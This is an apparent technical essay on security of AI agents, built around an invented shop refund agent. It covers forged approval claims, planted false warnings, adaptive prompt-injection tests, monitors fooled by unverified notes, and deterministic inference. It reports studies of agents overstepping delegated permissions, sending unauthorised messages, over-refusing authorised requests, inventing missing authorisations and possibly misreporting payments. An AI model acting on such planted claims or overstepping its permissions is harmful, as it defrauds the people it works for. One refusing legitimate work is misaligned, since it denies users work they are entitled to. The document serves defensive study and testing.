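| Parameter | In this request | What the email and order record establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer, reporting what the department head said | The address the email came from |
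| Recipient | The refund agent, which can pay | The shop's mailbox received it |
| Subject | The customer and the damaged order | The order exists |
| Information type | A request to pay $400 | The amount requested |
| Transmission principle | The shop pays if the department head has approved | Only that the email says so |

The agent has to identify the parameters and then judge whether the norms allow the action. An attacker can interfere with either step. The email might present the customer's own statement as the department head's, which falsifies a parameter. Or it might describe everything accurately but make a refusal look harmful to the shop, to influence the agent's judgement of the norms. An attacker can also put a permitted request and a forbidden one in the same message. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that the same action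 can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and for what purpose. A filter that looks for malicious commands therefore misses the information needed to tell the two apart.

### The theorem

Suppose the department head approves the $400 refund by phone, nobody has recorded the approval yet, and the customer mentions it in an email. Now suppose instead that nobody approved the refund, and a dishonest customer sends an identical email. The order record and the empty approval file are also the same in both cases.

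Call the honest situation w⁺, the fraudulent one w⁻, and the payment a. Let O(w) be the agent's observation in situation w. It includes everything available when the agent decides, such as the conversation history, its memory, tool results and the results of any checks it has run. The theorem assumes that:

- the payment is appropriate in w⁺ and inappropriate in w⁻;
- an attacker can produce the unverified part of the observation in w⁻ by changing only inputs under his control, without contradicting any verified evidence;
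- O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

The proof is short:

1. The agent decides from its observation, so each observation o fixes a probability of paying.
2. Both situations give the same observation, so the agent pays with the same probability p in both.
3. In w⁻, the agent therefore carries out the attack with probability p.
4. In w⁺, it blocks the legitimate payment with probability 1 − p.
5. The two error probabilities add up to p + (1 − p) = 1.

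In symbols,

Pr[pay | w⁻] + Pr[do not pay | w⁺] = 1

At least one of the errors therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more. A deterministic refund agent has p = 0 or p = 1, so it either refuses every honest customer in this position or pays every fraudster who imitates one. A randomized agent with p = 0.3 pays 30% of the fraudsters and refuses 70% of the honest customers. Allowing retries changes the two error probabilities, but they still add up to 1. If each customer may send the request five times and the agent decides independently each time, a fraudster is paid with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, and an honest customer is refused all five times with probability of about 17%.

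The proof does not depend on how the agent reasons, so a better model faces the same limit, as does a human clerk who sees the same screen. The only demanding assumption is that the two observations are identical. Real emails differ, but a standard result in statistics covers observations that are merely similar. If the observations in honest and fraudulent cases have distributions at statistical distance d, the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − d, which is 0.8 when d is 0.2. The attacker writes the fraudulent emails, so he can reduce d by copying the honest ones.

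### What the two errors cost

The shop could accept that it will make errors and choose the cheaper kind. Let q be the share of forged requests among those the agent can't tell apart, F the loss from paying a forged request, and B the loss from refusing an honest one. The expected loss per request is

p q F + (1 − p)(1 − q) B

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest value is at p = 0 or p = 1, and randomizing never gives a lower value than the better of those two choices. Paying costs less when q is below B / (F + B).

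Suppose the shop gets 1,000 of these requests a year, of which 50 are forged. Paying a forged request costs the shop $400, and refusing an honest customer costs it $100 in staff time and lost business. Paying everyone costs 50 × $400 = $20,000, while refusing everyone costs 950 × $100 = $95,000. Paying each request with probability p = 0.3 has an expected cost of $72,500. Paying everyone is the cheapest option as long as less than 20% of the requests are forged.

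The 5% forgery rate in this calculation depends on the shop's earlier policy as well as on its customers. Once fraudsters learn that the agent pays, they send more requests. With 950 honest requests a year, paying becomes the worse policy at the 238th forged request, and a thousand forged requests would cost $400,000. The shop's past records don't show this risk because fraudsters had less reason to try under the earlier policy.

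Randomizing can at least discourage an attacker if each attempt costs them something. If an attempt costs a fraudster $20 in effort and risk, it stops being profitable when p, the probability that the agent grants the request, falls below 5%. But then the agent also refuses more than 95% of the honest customers whose approval it can't confirm.

Refusing isn't a safe default either, because an attacker may want the agent to refuse. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false compliance warnings in 51 tasks that agents should have completed. The warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash on 9.8% of the tasks under ordinary instructions and on 86.3% under instructions to put caution first. With the cautious instructions but no warnings, the model still completed 96% of the tasks. The cautious instructions also raised the share of tasks that the warnings stopped from 21.6% to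 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. A competitor or an angry customer could use the same method to stop the shop's refunds.

### Errors that the agents could have avoided

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. In the attack version, the user has asked for a task such as summarising the inbox, and the email falsely suggests that the assistant already has permission to reply. In the benign version, the user has authorised replies, and a neutral clause replaces the false one. The two emails otherwise match closely in length, tone and vocabulary, and the attack emails don't contain the overt commands that earlier prompt injections relied on.

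Existing detectors had AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. A detector gives each email a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack email scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5, so the 0.43 result is slightly worse than guessing.

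These detectors look for instructions, so they unsurprisingly fail on emails that mislead in another way. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes this point about evidence in criminal investigations, where such a detector does not flag planted text that contains only a false claim. A detector that flagged every claim of prior permission might do better on the email pairs, but only because none of the benign emails contains a true one. In the shop, it would flag honest customers. False claims don't always mislead models, though. The same paper reports an experiment in which planted comments saying that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This may be because a reviewer can inspect the code and doesn't need to believe the comment.

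Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also compared how often agents sent an email with and without the user's authority. They conclude that current safety training may make agents send fewer authorised emails and more unauthorised ones. When an automated attacker could revise its emails after each failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

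The theorem doesn't explain these errors. In every email pair, the user's instruction shows whether the agent may send, and the attacker cannot change that instruction. An agent that took permission only from the user would get both versions right. The same applies to two other experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, neither of which involves an attacker.

In one of them, a user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something outside that permission. The agent should then check with the user. The 300 scenarios cover email, programming, project management and finance. The prompt used to generate them describes a worry that a series of routine requests would make agents careless, but the opposite happened:

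| Model | Exceeded its permission, no history | Exceeded its permission, after 1 to 10 routine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models carried out more than 91% of permitted requests with or without the history, so the history hadn't simply made them reluctant to act. The earlier requests apparently showed them what the user had meant by a vague permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could widen the agent's idea of what it may do.

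The other experiment tests whether agents treat authority for one request as authority for another. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asks the agent to do something it is allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, and also to send a message to an outside contact, which the agent's principal has not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal added that outside messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Adding a sentence to the instructions therefore helps a lot, provided someone foresees the need for it. At the shop, an employee might similarly ask the agent to correct an address and mention in the same email that the customer would like a refund.

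### Identical evidence

The theorem itself applies to two experiments in which agents saw the same text whether a claim was true or false. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as approving a $100 expense claim. Adding an authenticated delegation of authority raised p, the probability that Claude chose the protected action, by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false and by about as much when it was true. The difference between the true and false versions never exceeded 4.2 points in either direction, so the delegation did not help Claude tell them apart.

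Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, wrote 135 pairs of office scenarios in which the agent should carry out a request in one half and refuse it in the other. For example, a memo asks for a client's contact list, and its author is either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. Without extra information, the input to the model is identical in both halves. Siu and colleagues then added a label with each document's verified source, a list of what the session may do, or both. Adding up the two error rates from their results for ten models gives this:

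| What the agent had | Carried out an unauthorised request | Failed to carry out an authorised request | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 59.9% | 39.1% | 99.0% |
| Source labels | 45.5% | 36.8% | 82.3% |
| List of permissions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 55.7% |
| Both | 14.5% | 37.1% | 51.6% |
| Both, with a perfect outside block on unauthorised calls | 0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |

When the context has no information about authority, the sum is within about one percentage point of the theorem's 100%, a difference consistent with random variation between runs. The models got both halves right in 5.8% of the pairs and both halves wrong in 4.7%. These rates should be about equal if the models are effectively guessing, because both outcomes require the model to act on one of two identical inputs and not on the other.

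Information about authority makes it possible to tell whether an action is legitimate, but the models used it mainly to refuse more of the unauthorised requests. On average, they still failed on 37% to 39% of the authorised ones, whatever information they had. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning anyone's authority. In 12%, it wrote that an authorisation was missing, although the system had not indicated this. The outside block can't correct these failures because it can only stop calls, not make ones that the model has left out. Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

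### Checks that separate the two situations

The theorem is conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. They split the observation into verified evidence z and unverified information u:

O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

If the department head signs a record of every approval when giving it, the observation z contains a valid signature in the honest situation but not in the fraudulent one. The theorem then no longer applies to this pair, and an agent that pays only when the signature is present makes neither error. The agent could also tell the situations apart by asking the department head.

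The "always" in the paper's title therefore depends on a different argument. Attackers can invent unlimited stories, while each check covers only some claims, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect fully autonomous agents to face ambiguous cases more and more often. This argument is plausible for an assistant that runs somebody's whole inbox, where much of the authority comes from casual remarks. It is less convincing for the refund agent, whose payments depend on one kind of approval that the shop can easily record. Even where an indistinguishable pair exists, the theorem doesn't show how often it comes up or how much money is at stake.

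A check can distinguish legitimate actions from illegitimate ones only if the attacker can't influence its result. Email headers and notes such as "verified by the finance team" fail this test when they arrive inside the message. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) explains that a claim about where a message came from is part of the message's content and proves nothing about the message. In its experiments, realistic forged labels raised the share of attacks that Claude failed to refuse from 13% to 52%, even though the system prompt described incoming content as untrusted. Proof has to come from outside the message, for instance from a digital signature or the identity of the channel. Similarly, according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a person's approval is an independent check only if a compromised agent couldn't have produced it and it states exactly what the person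 approved.

The same kind of check also protects against false warnings. Xiao told agents to compare a warning with official records or the underlying document before stopping work, and labelled each source with its level of trust. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then completed all 15 document tasks, up from 27% and 13% under the caution-first instructions. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 33% to 73%. Forging the labels made little difference. But when Xiao changed the official records, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the tasks. Stopping was the correct response to the altered records, so an attacker who can write to them can defeat the check.

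Even a genuine signature proves only that somebody endorsed a claim. Zhu and colleagues placed a check of signed proofs inside the payment tool. In trials where the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action 52.1% and 54.2% of the time, and the tool carried out none of these requests. But a false claim with a valid signature from a compromised signer can pass. Zhu and colleagues measure this exposure by the size of the smallest group of signers whose compromise is enough to produce a valid proof:

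κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all groups Q that may authorise action x

κ is 1 if the department head alone can approve refunds, and 2 if any two of three managers must sign. The second value holds only if the managers keep separate credentials, because κ is still 1 when an attacker can get two managers' keys by stealing one laptop.

A claim should keep a record of whether it was checked, just as it should keep its source label. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave AI safety monitors risky actions with notes about their authorisation. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 6% of the actions when the note said that another agent had asserted, without verification, that somebody had authorised the action, and 98.5% when it said only that the action was authorised. This qualification can disappear without an attacker. When five small models shortened such notes for storage in memory, they dropped it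 in 36% to 90% of cases. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others still approved them or began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field that stays with the claim. For the refund agent, this means that a summary of the customer's email should include a field marked "approval not verified", which the payment tool can read without interpreting prose.

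### Accepting less usefulness

Other researchers accept the trade-off and choose to block actions whose legitimacy is unclear. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they propose deliberately limiting what agents can do. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One of their examples is a customer-service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order or pointing to the page for changing a password. A hostile message can at worst make it choose the wrong action. Isolation designs apply the same principle to agents with more freedom.

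In the theorem's terms, this sets p = 0 whenever the only evidence for a consequential action is unverified. The agent then never carries out an attack that relies on such evidence, but it also blocks every legitimate action that has no better evidence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that tests which count only violations don't show what an agent loses by refusing every ambiguous request.

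An agent that requires a record will refuse legitimate requests that lack one, but its owner can often reduce the number of such requests. When the department head has approved a customer's refund by phone, the agent can reply that the refund is waiting for a signature, and the department head can sign that afternoon. The refund is then delayed instead of wrongly refused. This works less well for a personal assistant, whose user would have to sign a record for every small favour. The two positions also overlap, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves suggest a design in which the model reasons about context while another layer checks claims against reliable records.

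### Which claims need an outside check

Nobody can check every statement in every email. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give a rule for choosing, which they developed for agents whose stored information may be out of date. An agent can proceed, decline, or pay for a check and then decide. The choice depends on five quantities:

- q, the probability that the claim is false;
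- θ, the loss from acting on a false claim;
- κ, the cost of declining (a different quantity from the number of signers above);
- c, the cost of the check;
- r, the probability that the check gives the right answer.

Proceeding has an expected loss of qθ, and declining costs κ. If the agent checks, proceeds after a confirmation and declines after a refutation, the expected loss is

c + q(1 − r)θ + [qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)]κ

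The middle term is the loss from false claims that the check wrongly confirms. The last term is the loss from declining after the check refutes a claim, whether or not the refutation is correct.

Suppose that 10% of claims are false, declining any claim costs $100, and a check costs $5 and is right 95% of the time. For a $400 refund, the expected cost is $40 if the agent pays without checking, $100 if it declines, and $21 if it checks first, so it should check. At these figures, the agent should pay refunds under $200 without a check, check those between $200 and $16,200, and decline larger ones without checking, because the risk remaining after a confirmation would be too large to justify the check.

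A check that can't change the decision is worthless, however much uncertainty it removes. For example, if a check refutes the claim behind a $100 refund, the claim has about a 68% chance of being false, so paying has an expected loss of $68. That is less than the $100 cost of declining, so the agent would pay whatever the check showed. In a test with simulated tools, Wang and colleagues' system spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. It let no harmful action through, but allowed only 44% of actions to proceed.

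The rule needs two changes before the shop can use it against fraud. An attacker who learns that refunds under $200 go unchecked will repeatedly ask for $199. If this makes half the claims false, the limit for paying without a check falls to about $116. The shop should therefore choose q according to what attackers could do once they know the rule. The model also includes a $100 cost for declining a fraudulent request, but turning away a fraudster costs the shop almost nothing. With that cost removed, a cheap and reliable check saves more than it costs even on small refunds.

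The refund agent should check a claim when a payment depends on it, the person making it could gain by lying, and a source outside that person's control can show whether it is true. The approval meets all of these conditions, and looking up a signed record takes almost no effort, so the agent should do it for every refund. A customer's remark that the damaged lamp was a birthday present doesn't affect the payment, so nobody needs to check it. The damage is harder to verify, because there may be no record to compare with the customer's description. In that case, the shop can pay for an inspection or decide how many false claims it is willing to accept.

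## Making runs repeatable, and what that proves

Once the shop has decided which claims its refund agent must check, a tester can see whether the agent checks them. Suppose the tester sends the $400 email with no approval on file, and the agent refuses to pay. The tester wants to know whether the agent would refuse the same email tomorrow, and how much a second refusal would prove.

### Where the variation comes from

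Before a model picks a token, it computes a score z(i) for every possible token i. Software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all tokens j

T is the temperature. If the only two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5.

At T = 0 there is no random draw, but the text can still change, because the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

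```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer can't store a number that large precisely enough to include tenths, so in the first line it rounds the 0.1 away.

The article shows that a language model's results vary mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The variation mostly doesn't come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results in that order, as engineers often assume. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

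Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The same set of requests always gives the same results, so an operator could truthfully call the server deterministic, even though each user sees answers that vary for no visible reason.

These rounding differences rarely matter. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, on four models and four types of processor. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger variations occurred where a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because, by the formula above, with two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, and p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

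At temperature 0, rounding can therefore change the text only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. If the refund agent's next token has a 0.501 probability of starting a payment and a 0.499 probability of starting a question to the department head, other customers' traffic could determine which one the agent starts.

### A thousand answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

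The engineers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, with batch-invariant ones. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, it can always split a long sum into pieces of 256 numbers instead of choosing the piece size to suit the number of free cores. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

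Repeatability made the server slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one kernel.

### One changed token in a long run

In an agent, a changed token can also alter the next tool call and everything that follows from it.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They gave programming agents 500 software problems whose solutions automated tests can mark. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software around the model) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem, making 60,000 attempts in total. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of a combination's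 ten runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this spread. The standard deviation between runs stayed the same for two of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and rose by up to half a percentage point for the other four. These increases could be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by roughly a quarter. Temperature 0 only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically diverged at token 5 with the usual temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0, which is still very early in a run.

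In one example at temperature 0, two runs of the same agent produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

The temperature also affected how many problems the agents solved. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for convenience may therefore be testing a noticeably different agent from the one in use.

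An average also hides how consistent an agent is. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the first of these figures from the ten runs. If c of the ten runs succeed on a problem, the chance that five of them picked at random include a success is

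1 − C(10 − c, 5) / C(10, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For c = 3 this is about 92%. The same calculation works for attacks. If an email causes an unapproved payment in 3 of 10 runs, a tester who looks at one of those runs has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and one who looks at five has an 8% chance. How many runs a tester needs is a question for the next section.

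### What a user can get in 2026

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can switch on a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang, the two best-known serving programs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta version that may run slower, and lists the models it has been tried on. SGLang's mode was 34% slower on average when it came out, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

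Both modes also work above temperature 0 if the user supplies a seed, a number that determines the random draws. SGLang uses the seed to compute a noise value g(i) for each token and picks the token with the highest z(i)/T + g(i). The same seed and input always give the same token, and across many seeds each token still appears with the right frequency.

The slowdown has been the main obstacle to wider use. *LLM-42* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) both look for faster methods. In a test by *LLM-42*, a single request that required determinism forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. *CoRun* measured losses of up to 74% and instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that most ordinary kernels add in the same order. More recently, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch.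 It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang. The outputs match only on the same deployment with the same model and settings.

Xin and colleagues also show why an average score is a poor check on repeatability. With ordinary serving, varying only the load changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's final answer on 33 of 1,319 maths problems. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the number of correct answers that became wrong nearly equalled the number of wrong answers that became correct. A refund agent could likewise make the same number of errors on a quiet day and a busy one, but affect different customers.

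A serving engine's deterministic mode may not be deterministic for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the exact scores that models produced when the server changed the batch, split the prompt differently or reused earlier computations. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both that mode and SGLang's deterministic mode failed some comparisons in every category. Qin and colleagues also built a serving engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but the proof relies on some unverified parts, including the compiler that turns the kernels into code for the graphics processor.

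Runs on hosted models are harder to repeat. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers a seed and a "fingerprint" that shows when the company has changed its systems, but promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Microsoft warns that responses commonly vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes its seed as best effort. Anthropic doesn't let testers set the temperature to 0 on Claude 4.7 and later models. According to its *Model deprecations*, requests that set the temperature fail in the API version of October 21, 2026, and earlier versions reject any value but the default for these models.

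### Repeatable, stable and secure

Suppose the shop runs its own model in a deterministic mode that works perfectly. The tester sends the $400 email 1,000 times, and the agent refuses every time. The 1,000 refusals give no more information about the agent than the first one did, because the other 999 runs could not have ended differently.

Three properties are easy to confuse. Let A(T, U) be the agent's action given trusted inputs T and untrusted inputs U.

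- The agent is repeatable if every run with the same T and U gives the same action.
- It is stable if A(T, U) = A(T, U′) whenever U′ differs from U only in harmless ways, such as a different greeting.
- It is secure, for a given rule, if the rule permits A(T, U) for every U that an attacker could write.

An agent that makes the same decision every time it reads one email can still decide differently if the wording changes slightly. The agent that refused 1,000 times might pay every time if the customer opened with "Dear team" instead of "Hello", because the new greeting shifts the scores enough to reverse a near-tie. Removing the rounding differences makes the result of a near-tie repeatable for one exact email, but doesn't ensure the same decision on the next customer's slightly different email.

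Repeatability does not imply security either. Suppose an agent pays a refund whenever an email claims that the department head has approved it. The agent is perfectly repeatable, and it is also stable, since rewording the claim makes no difference, but any customer can get money from it by lying. Qin and colleagues similarly note that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism while computing the wrong outputs.

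An agent can also be secure without being repeatable. With `may_pay` in the payment tool, the refund agent might pay an approved refund today and ask an unnecessary question tomorrow, but it never pays an unapproved one.

| Refund agent | Repeatable | Stable | Secure against unapproved payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, but small changes of wording tip its decision | Yes | No | No |
| Pays whenever an email claims approval | Yes | Yes | No |
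| Varies between runs, with `may_pay` in the payment tool | No | No | Yes |

### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should treat unexplained variation as a bug and fix it. If runs are repeatable, an engineer who sees the refund agent make a wrong payment can rerun the case, change one thing and see whether the agent still makes the wrong payment. A regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, is also easier to interpret if the old version always gives the same result. Xin and colleagues add that an outsider with the same deployment and settings could rerun a request and check that the output matches exactly.

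*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model defines a distribution over outputs and that looking at one fixed output hides most of it. In the paper's tests, deterministic runs underestimated the risk of rare dangerous outputs, which appeared only when the researchers sampled many outputs and varied the prompts. Models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed on reworded versions. The paper also notes that determinism makes an attack reliably repeatable once someone has found it. It prefers distributional reproducibility, meaning that each outcome keeps the same frequency across seeds, hardware and batches, but accepts that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

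Much of this criticism is about testing with a single run. Seeded sampling gives a tester both repeatability and variety. If the deployed refund agent samples its tokens and pays a refund in response to a certain fraudulent email 1% of the time, a single run at temperature 0 will probably show a refusal. A test with 1,000 seeds at the deployed temperature should show about ten payments, and the tester can replay each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues are right that the single run is misleading here, but the batch-invariant kernels don't cause the problem.

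If the deployed agent runs deterministically at temperature 0, the 1% outcome never happens for that exact email. The danger is then in emails that nobody has tested, so the tester has to vary the emails rather than run more seeds.

The shop can also use seeds to partly address the worry about repeatable attacks, by drawing a new secret seed for each real run and storing it in the log. An attacker then can't work out in advance which way a close decision will go, but the shop's engineers can still repeat the run. Secret seeds don't protect against an email that works with almost every seed.

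### What to fix and what to record

For many purposes, two runs don't need to match word for word. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest asking which differences affect the result that the rest of the process uses. They define a function π that picks out the relevant properties of a result y, and treat two results as equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

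For the refund agent, π could return whether the agent paid, for which order, how much and to whom. Two refusals with different wording then count as the same result. But any difference that π leaves out goes unnoticed. If one refusal also promises the customer a refund next week, π must return promises too for the shop to notice.

Someone has to choose π and the conditions for passing before the first run, because it is tempting to excuse a strange result after seeing it. The agent must not be able to change them either. Mandl and colleagues also want the prompt, model version, inference settings, tools and permissions fixed in advance. For tests of the refund agent, the shop should keep the following the same in every run:

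- the exact model version, instructions and tool descriptions;
- the temperature in real use, and a list of seeds if the software accepts them;
- the agent's permissions and any checks inside its tools;
- the mailbox, order records, approvals and the date that the agent sees.

The tester should restore the shop's records before every run, a step that is easy to forget. If a test run pays a refund, the order record changes, and the next run starts from a different situation even if the model is deterministic. Testing with the same serving mode as in real use also helps, because an agent tested with batch-invariant kernels and deployed without them can decide a near-tie differently than it did in testing.

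For each run, the tester should store the full context, every tool call and its result, the final answer, the outcome of each check, the seed, and the versions of the serving software and hardware. For a hosted model, any fingerprint the provider returns can replace the software and hardware versions. Token probabilities are also worth keeping if the provider returns them, because Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show how sensitive it is to rounding. A refusal chosen with probability 0.51 deserves more tests than one chosen with probability 0.999, although both look the same in the agent's answer.

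A complete record matters most when nobody can repeat the run. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027, so a shop that tested its agent on that model in November 2026 won't be able to rerun the tests in February. The stored runs will then be the shop's only evidence of how the agent behaved, including in any later investigation of a disputed payment.

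## Measuring how often an agent can be manipulated

A single run shows what the refund agent did with one email. To measure how often an outsider can manipulate the agent, the shop needs many runs, and the measured rate depends heavily on choices the tester makes before the first run.

### A test plan

A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the harmful outcome. For the invented refund agent, this is a payment without a valid, unused approval in the shop's records.
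2. Build scenarios. Each combines an honest task, such as answering a customer about a late parcel, with something an attacker wants.
3. Fix what the attacker knows, which inputs he can change, what he sees after each attempt and how many attempts he gets.
4. Run each scenario several times with the attack and several times without it.
5. Report the attack success rate together with the agent's success on honest tasks.

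The tester should check the payment records for the harmful outcome, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, warns that a model can make a failed attack look successful, for instance by making up the secret instructions it appears to reveal. A refund agent could likewise write that it has paid when it hasn't. Selvi also shows an attack that failed at first but worked when the tester sent the same text again.

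The attacker in the test should know at least as much as a real one could find out. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the system's design, including its defences, and can revise the attacks, but cannot change the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. These assumptions are a sensible default for the shop too, because a fraudster can learn how the agent responds by writing to it, and former employees know the refund policy.

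Published attack success rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. For its browser extension, Anthropic gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reports successes as a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. Suppose the shop does the same in 20 scenarios, and the attacker obtains an unapproved payment in 5 of them, with 4 successful attempts in each. That is 20 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 1%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 25% of the scenarios. The 1% matters more than the 25% if the shop blocks a sender after one suspicious email, but the reverse is true if a fraudster can keep sending emails.

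An agent that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester should also measure how often the agent completes honest tasks. The tester should measure this both with and without attacks, since planted text can also stop legitimate work. The tester also needs a rule for counting runs that crash or time out. If some attacks cause crashes and the tester drops those runs, the reported rates leave out part of what the attacks did.

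### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

The common benchmark for such tests is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel booking service and a bank. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has planted instructions to send the attacker money. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, for a total of 629 test cases. After each run, code checks the simulated data to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

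A fixed set of attacks lets researchers compare agents under the same conditions and lets the shop repeat the same test after every update. But these attacks predate the defence, and developers can unintentionally tune the defence to them. Narisetty and colleagues argue that readers mistake resistance to the known attacks in such a benchmark for resistance to attackers in general. They report that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences, although the original tests of most of the twelve had found almost no successful attacks.

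AgentDojo also can't replace a test of the shop's own rule. Its attackers mostly want an extra action unrelated to the user's task, whereas a customer who lies about an approval wants the action the agent is there to perform. An agent could therefore do well on AgentDojo and still believe the customer's lie.

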